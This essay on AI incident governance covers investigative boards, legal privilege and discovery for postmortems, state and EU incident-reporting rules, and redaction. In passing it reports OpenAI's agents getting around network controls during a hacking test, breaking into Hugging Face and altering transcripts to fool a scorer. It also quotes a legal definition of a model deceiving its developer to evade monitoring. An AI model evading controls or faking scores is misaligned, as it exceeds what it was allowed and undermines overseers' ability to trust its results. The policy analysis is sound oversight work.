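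On 30 September, METR president Chris Painter told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. A congressional committee can already issue subpoenas, but its members have political reasons to look for someone to blame. A permanent board could build up technical staff between incidents.

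A board with these powers would fix the worst weaknesses of the inquiry at OpenAI. It could interview the on-call staff without OpenAI's consent and publish findings about the company's decisions. It would also have less reason to soften a report for fear of losing access. Still, several parts of the NTSB's model would need to change.

Arnold and Llerena would limit the scope of each investigation to the incident. That protects companies from open-ended searches, but a limit based on dates could exclude the causes. Investigators confined to the week of the attack on Hugging Face would miss the sighting in May and the training that came before it. The law should let investigators follow a contributing cause as far back as the evidence leads.

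The NTSB can take a damaged part to its own laboratory, but moving a copy of a powerful model to a government office would create another target for thieves. Outside investigators are targets too. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes nobody gained access to sensitive information. A board could instead leave the model on the company's computers, control who may use it, and record a digital fingerprint of every important file so that any later change could be detected.

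A lab may replace a model, and reuse its faulty reward or data in a successor, long before a typical NTSB investigation would end. The board would therefore need to publish established facts within about a month and issue urgent recommendations as soon as the evidence supported them.

Three people using about $400,000 of computing produced only a partial account of one incident. If the board investigated every odd action by an agent, it would soon do all of its investigations badly. It could instead investigate the few most serious incidents itself and check a random sample of the companies' own postmortems. Companies wouldn't know in advance which postmortems the board would check, so each would have a reason to do all of them properly.

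## Publishing a report that courts and regulators can use

A company's own postmortem, unlike an NTSB final report, can be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so an honest account of what went wrong may help the people suing. In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery, and plaintiffs can generally use a company's own statements against it.

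In May 2025, OpenAI admitted that it was wrong to launch the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts. Other labs can learn from that admission. But in November 2025, seven lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, and the plaintiffs' lawyers would want a jury to read OpenAI's admission.

The law already protects one part of a postmortem. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. Otherwise, they could present every action item as an admission of fault. But many courts apply this rule only to the repair and admit the investigation that led to it, including the analysis of causes.

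### Putting lawyers in charge

Companies often respond by having lawyers run the investigation. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. If an engineer tells the company's lawyer that the team skipped a test, the other side can't demand a record of the conversation, but it can ask the engineer under oath whether the team skipped the test.

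In a typical arrangement, an outside law firm hires the technical investigators and receives their report. Capital One tried this after a hacker took data on about 106 million people in 2019. The bank already had an incident-response contract with the security company Mandiant. After the breach, its law firm signed an agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work, and Mandiant sent its report to the law firm. The report then went to the bank's board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

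When customers sued Capital One over a data breach, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over its report on the breach. In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), the court found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit, so involving a law firm didn't make it protected work product. After its own data breach, the retailer Target had one team investigate for ordinary business purposes and a separate team help its lawyers. In 2015, a court let Target withhold most of the second team's documents.

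Rulings like these give companies a reason to keep reports away from the people who could use them, since wide circulation suggests that a report had a business purpose. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on data breaches and found that lawyers often tell investigators to leave out recommendations, or not to write a report at all. If only lawyers could read an AI lab's report, it couldn't go into an archive like Google's, and the engineers training the next model wouldn't see it.

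Target's arrangement would suit a lab better. Engineers would write an ordinary postmortem, assuming a court may read it, and lawyers would give separate advice about liability. Blameless writing helps because "the reviewer also read the value as seconds" is more useful and less damaging than "the reviewer was careless". Lawyers can reasonably ask engineers to avoid legal conclusions such as "negligent" and to label guesses, but shouldn't remove a contributing cause.

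### Reports that the law requires

Governments now require AI developers to report some incidents, whatever their lawyers would prefer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

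- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. Such a risk involves a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, for example through a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
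- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Most behavior failures fall outside this definition. Even the theft of a lab's most powerful model wouldn't qualify unless someone got hurt. Only deception can count before any harm occurs, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes is a difference from EU law.

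The deception clause is hard to apply to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents got around its network controls, and the hacking test they were taking wasn't designed to make them deceive OpenAI. But the known deception mostly involved altering transcripts to fool a scorer. A lawyer could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, or that the episode didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Since reports to the state are confidential, outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI filed one.

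The EU AI Act has a lower threshold for harm. Its definition of a "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, describes one way to comply. The code's reporting deadlines also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone is injured. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models begin on 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on the independent website EU Artificial Intelligence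 Act.

| | Deadline | Analysis of causes | Who receives the report | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery | Not required | Office of Emergency Services, which may share it within government | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | Not required, though the state may add rules on information after an incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may share it within government | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymized yearly summary from 2028 |
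| Illinois | 72 hours, counted as in New York | Not required | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who may share it within government | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymized yearly summary by 2029 |
| EU code | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm | Required | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Officials must follow the AI Act's confidentiality rules |

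All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be read as saying that incident reporting in Illinois starts in 2028, but under the statute that date applies to safety frameworks and audits, not to incident reports.

A company could comply with any of the three states' laws by filing one paragraph that gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. That is enough for an alert, and few developers could identify causes within 72 hours. But none of the three laws requires a fuller account later.

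Under the EU code, a company's initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The final report must include a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them, and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe related patterns, such as those in data on near misses. The code doesn't expressly require an account of decisions by staff, such as the advice in June that OpenAI's hacking test didn't need to stop, though these could be part of the chain of events.

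The confidentiality rules protect companies less than they might appear to. An exemption from public-records laws stops a journalist from getting the report from the state, but a plaintiff can still demand the company's own copy in discovery. New York and Illinois don't let victims sue for violations of these laws, but victims keep their other legal remedies. Signatories to the EU code recognize that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but this wouldn't stop an American court from admitting the report as evidence.

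### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Regulators can also ask for much more than these reports contain. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). In a separate, earlier inquiry, the FTC asked seven companies how their chatbots affect children and teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025).

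The FTC can demand a company's internal postmortem, so leaving details out of the published report does little to protect the company. Even a justified investigation can change what people write. Engineers who expect a regulator to read their internal postmortem may leave out a doubt or mention it only in conversation, and then their colleagues never learn of it.

The FTC's power over deceptive practices may also discourage companies from making specific promises. If a company announces that it will test every model for sycophancy before launch and then skips the test, the FTC could call the announcement deceptive. A promise to "keep improving our evaluations" is legally much safer, but Google's engineers reject action items that vague.

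### Proposals to protect candid reports

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose an AI version of NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots. NIST, the US standards agency, would run a voluntary, anonymized incident database, and disclosure of severe incidents would be mandatory. They also suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, which would give companies a financial reason to look for causes. The idea may be sound even though an AI insurance company led the report and insurers would benefit from the data.

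AI failure reports would be harder to anonymize than aviation reports. Once NASA removes the pilot's name and flight number from a report about a missed altitude, the report could have come from any of thousands of pilots. There are only a few leading AI labs, so a report that agents had turned a package store into a message board would point to OpenAI even if it didn't name the company. NIST could delay such reports or combine several into one, but that would make them less useful to engineers.

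SB 53 and SB 315 protect employees who work on critical safety risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation. Both laws also require large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The FAA offers leniency to pilots who report their own mistakes, but neither law offers this to engineers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would give companies much more protection. Developers would not be liable for critical harms that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This "safe harbor" rewards a company for publishing its plans before an accident, not for explaining the accident honestly afterwards. People harmed by ordinary carelessness would also have no claim against the developer.

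A strong objection to any such protection is that injured people need the same facts as engineers. Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager's delusions and the family sues. The family may have a record of the conversation, but only the company knows whether its tests had predicted the behavior, how many other users experienced it, and who approved the launch. After a plane crash, NTSB investigators collect this kind of evidence, and a jury can see their factual reports. No agency does that for AI. If labs got aviation's protection from lawsuits without its independent investigators, this family would be worse off than the families of plane crash victims.

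Lawsuits can also produce safety data. The Closed Claims Project pooled information from medical malpractice claims, and Trout and colleagues credit the resulting best practices with helping to reduce deaths sharply. Disclosing errors may also cost companies less than their lawyers fear. The University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes may explain some of the drop, but it found no evidence that disclosure greatly increased claims.

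Hospitals also have a more limited legal protection that could suit AI. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, they can send analyses of errors to specialized safety organizations, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain those analyses. Patients can still get their medical records. A similar law for AI could protect a team's written analysis of causes while leaving transcripts, test results and the dates of decisions open to discovery. Regulators would receive everything. A company would lose the protection if it reported late, destroyed evidence or acted recklessly. This seems the fairest of the proposals, because it protects analysis that companies would otherwise avoid writing for fear of lawsuits, and still lets victims prove what happened.

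### What a public version may omit

Even a candid company has good reasons to leave some things out:

- **User data.** Removing names may not be enough, because an unusual job, a town and a date can together identify someone. A writer can paraphrase a conversation, or publish a count of similar ones.
- **Details that would help an attacker.** These include working passwords, unrepaired security flaws and prompts that still defeat a model's safeguards. The report can name the type of weakness at once and give the details after the repair.
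- **Trade secrets.** Companies can easily stretch this reason too far. OpenAI could have reported roughly how much more weight it gave users' ratings in the GPT-4o update without publishing the exact weights.

The public version of the report should include earlier warnings, the number of people affected and the decision to launch, even if these details are embarrassing. It should identify people by role instead of name.

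Readers also need to know where something is missing. When developers redact the safety documents that the three state laws make them publish, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. This doesn't apply to voluntary postmortems, but labs could easily adopt it. The outside investigators at OpenAI did something similar by marking the paraphrases that replaced excerpts. An invented example might read:

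> [Removed: two prompts, about 90 words. They still make the released model ignore its safeguards. An outside evaluator has read them. We will publish them once we have fixed the problem, and will review this decision by 1 March.]

In place of each omitted passage, the company should state how much is missing, who has seen it and when readers can expect it. If it used only a black bar, readers wouldn't know whether the bar covered an attack method or a manager's decision. The company should give regulators the full text with the same paragraph numbers, so that they can compare the two versions and challenge any omission.
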